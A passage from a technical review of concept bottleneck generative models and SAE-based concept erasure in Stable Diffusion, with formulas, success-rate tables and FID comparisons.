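Researchers can avoid looking for units by designing a generator around them. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, add a layer with a separate slot for each of a list of concepts, such as smiling or lipstick. Everything that the later layers receive passes through this bottleneck. For each concept $i$, the layer produces one vector for when the concept is present, $w_i^+$, and one for when it is absent, $w_i^-$, and mixes them according to the estimated probability $c_i$ that it is present:

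$$w_i = c_i\, w_i^{+} + (1 - c_i)\, w_i^{-}$$

The experimenter sets $c_i$ to 1 to insert a smile and to 0 to remove it. One more slot holds whatever the list leaves out, and training pushes its vector to be at right angles to the others.

To test insertion, Ismail and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in which a classifier did not find the concept, turned the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then found it. The table compares the results with those of ordinary generators that receive the concepts as an input.

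| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with bottleneck | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| ACGAN, an ordinary GAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| Diffusion model with bottleneck | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Diffusion model with classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

The bottleneck helped in every case, sometimes greatly. But even the best generator failed to add the concept about three times out of four, so a slot labeled "smiling" is evidently not enough to produce a smile. One possible reason is that the extra slot's vector can be at right angles to the one for smiling and still carry related information, such as the shape of the cheeks, which the later layers could use to draw a straight face.

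Image quality fell only slightly when Ismail and colleagues trained a GAN with a bottleneck from the start. FID on faces rose from 9.0 to 9.1, according to a comparison in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025). That paper instead added a bottleneck to a finished GAN, which took 14 hours on one processor, compared with 50 for the earlier method. This gave better control over the concepts but worse pictures. FID rose from 7.66 to 9.52, and to 9.65 when the researchers changed a concept in the bottleneck.

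The loss of quality disappeared, with an FID of 7.67, when the researchers used the bottleneck only as a guide. They searched for a change to the GAN's internal vector that would make the bottleneck register the desired concept, then let the GAN draw the picture as usual. But this method gives up the separate slots, because the change can affect any part of the vector. The GAN draws better pictures when its concepts stay mixed together.

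Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, build the units into the SAE and leave the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged. They first train an ordinary SAE and find the feature most specific to each concept. They then continue training with an extra reward whenever that feature responds strongly to pictures whose prompt names the concept. This is meant to undo splitting, so that a concept such as bears has one feature instead of several.

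To erase bears, the program multiplies the bear feature by a negative number whenever that feature is more active than average. On a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, the method's object scores averaged 91.51%. Having one feature per concept also cut the search for good settings by 96.67%. When Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects one after another, accuracy was 28.4% better than with the previous SAE method.

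This success does not show that Stable Diffusion has a single part for bears, because the extra training changed the SAE, and detaching the SAE restores the original generator exactly. Using a negative multiplier also tests more than the loss of the feature, as it did with the cats in FLUX. The researchers report that the pictures kept their overall quality, which is hard to reconcile with the artifacts that the same group later described in *Look But Don't Touch*.
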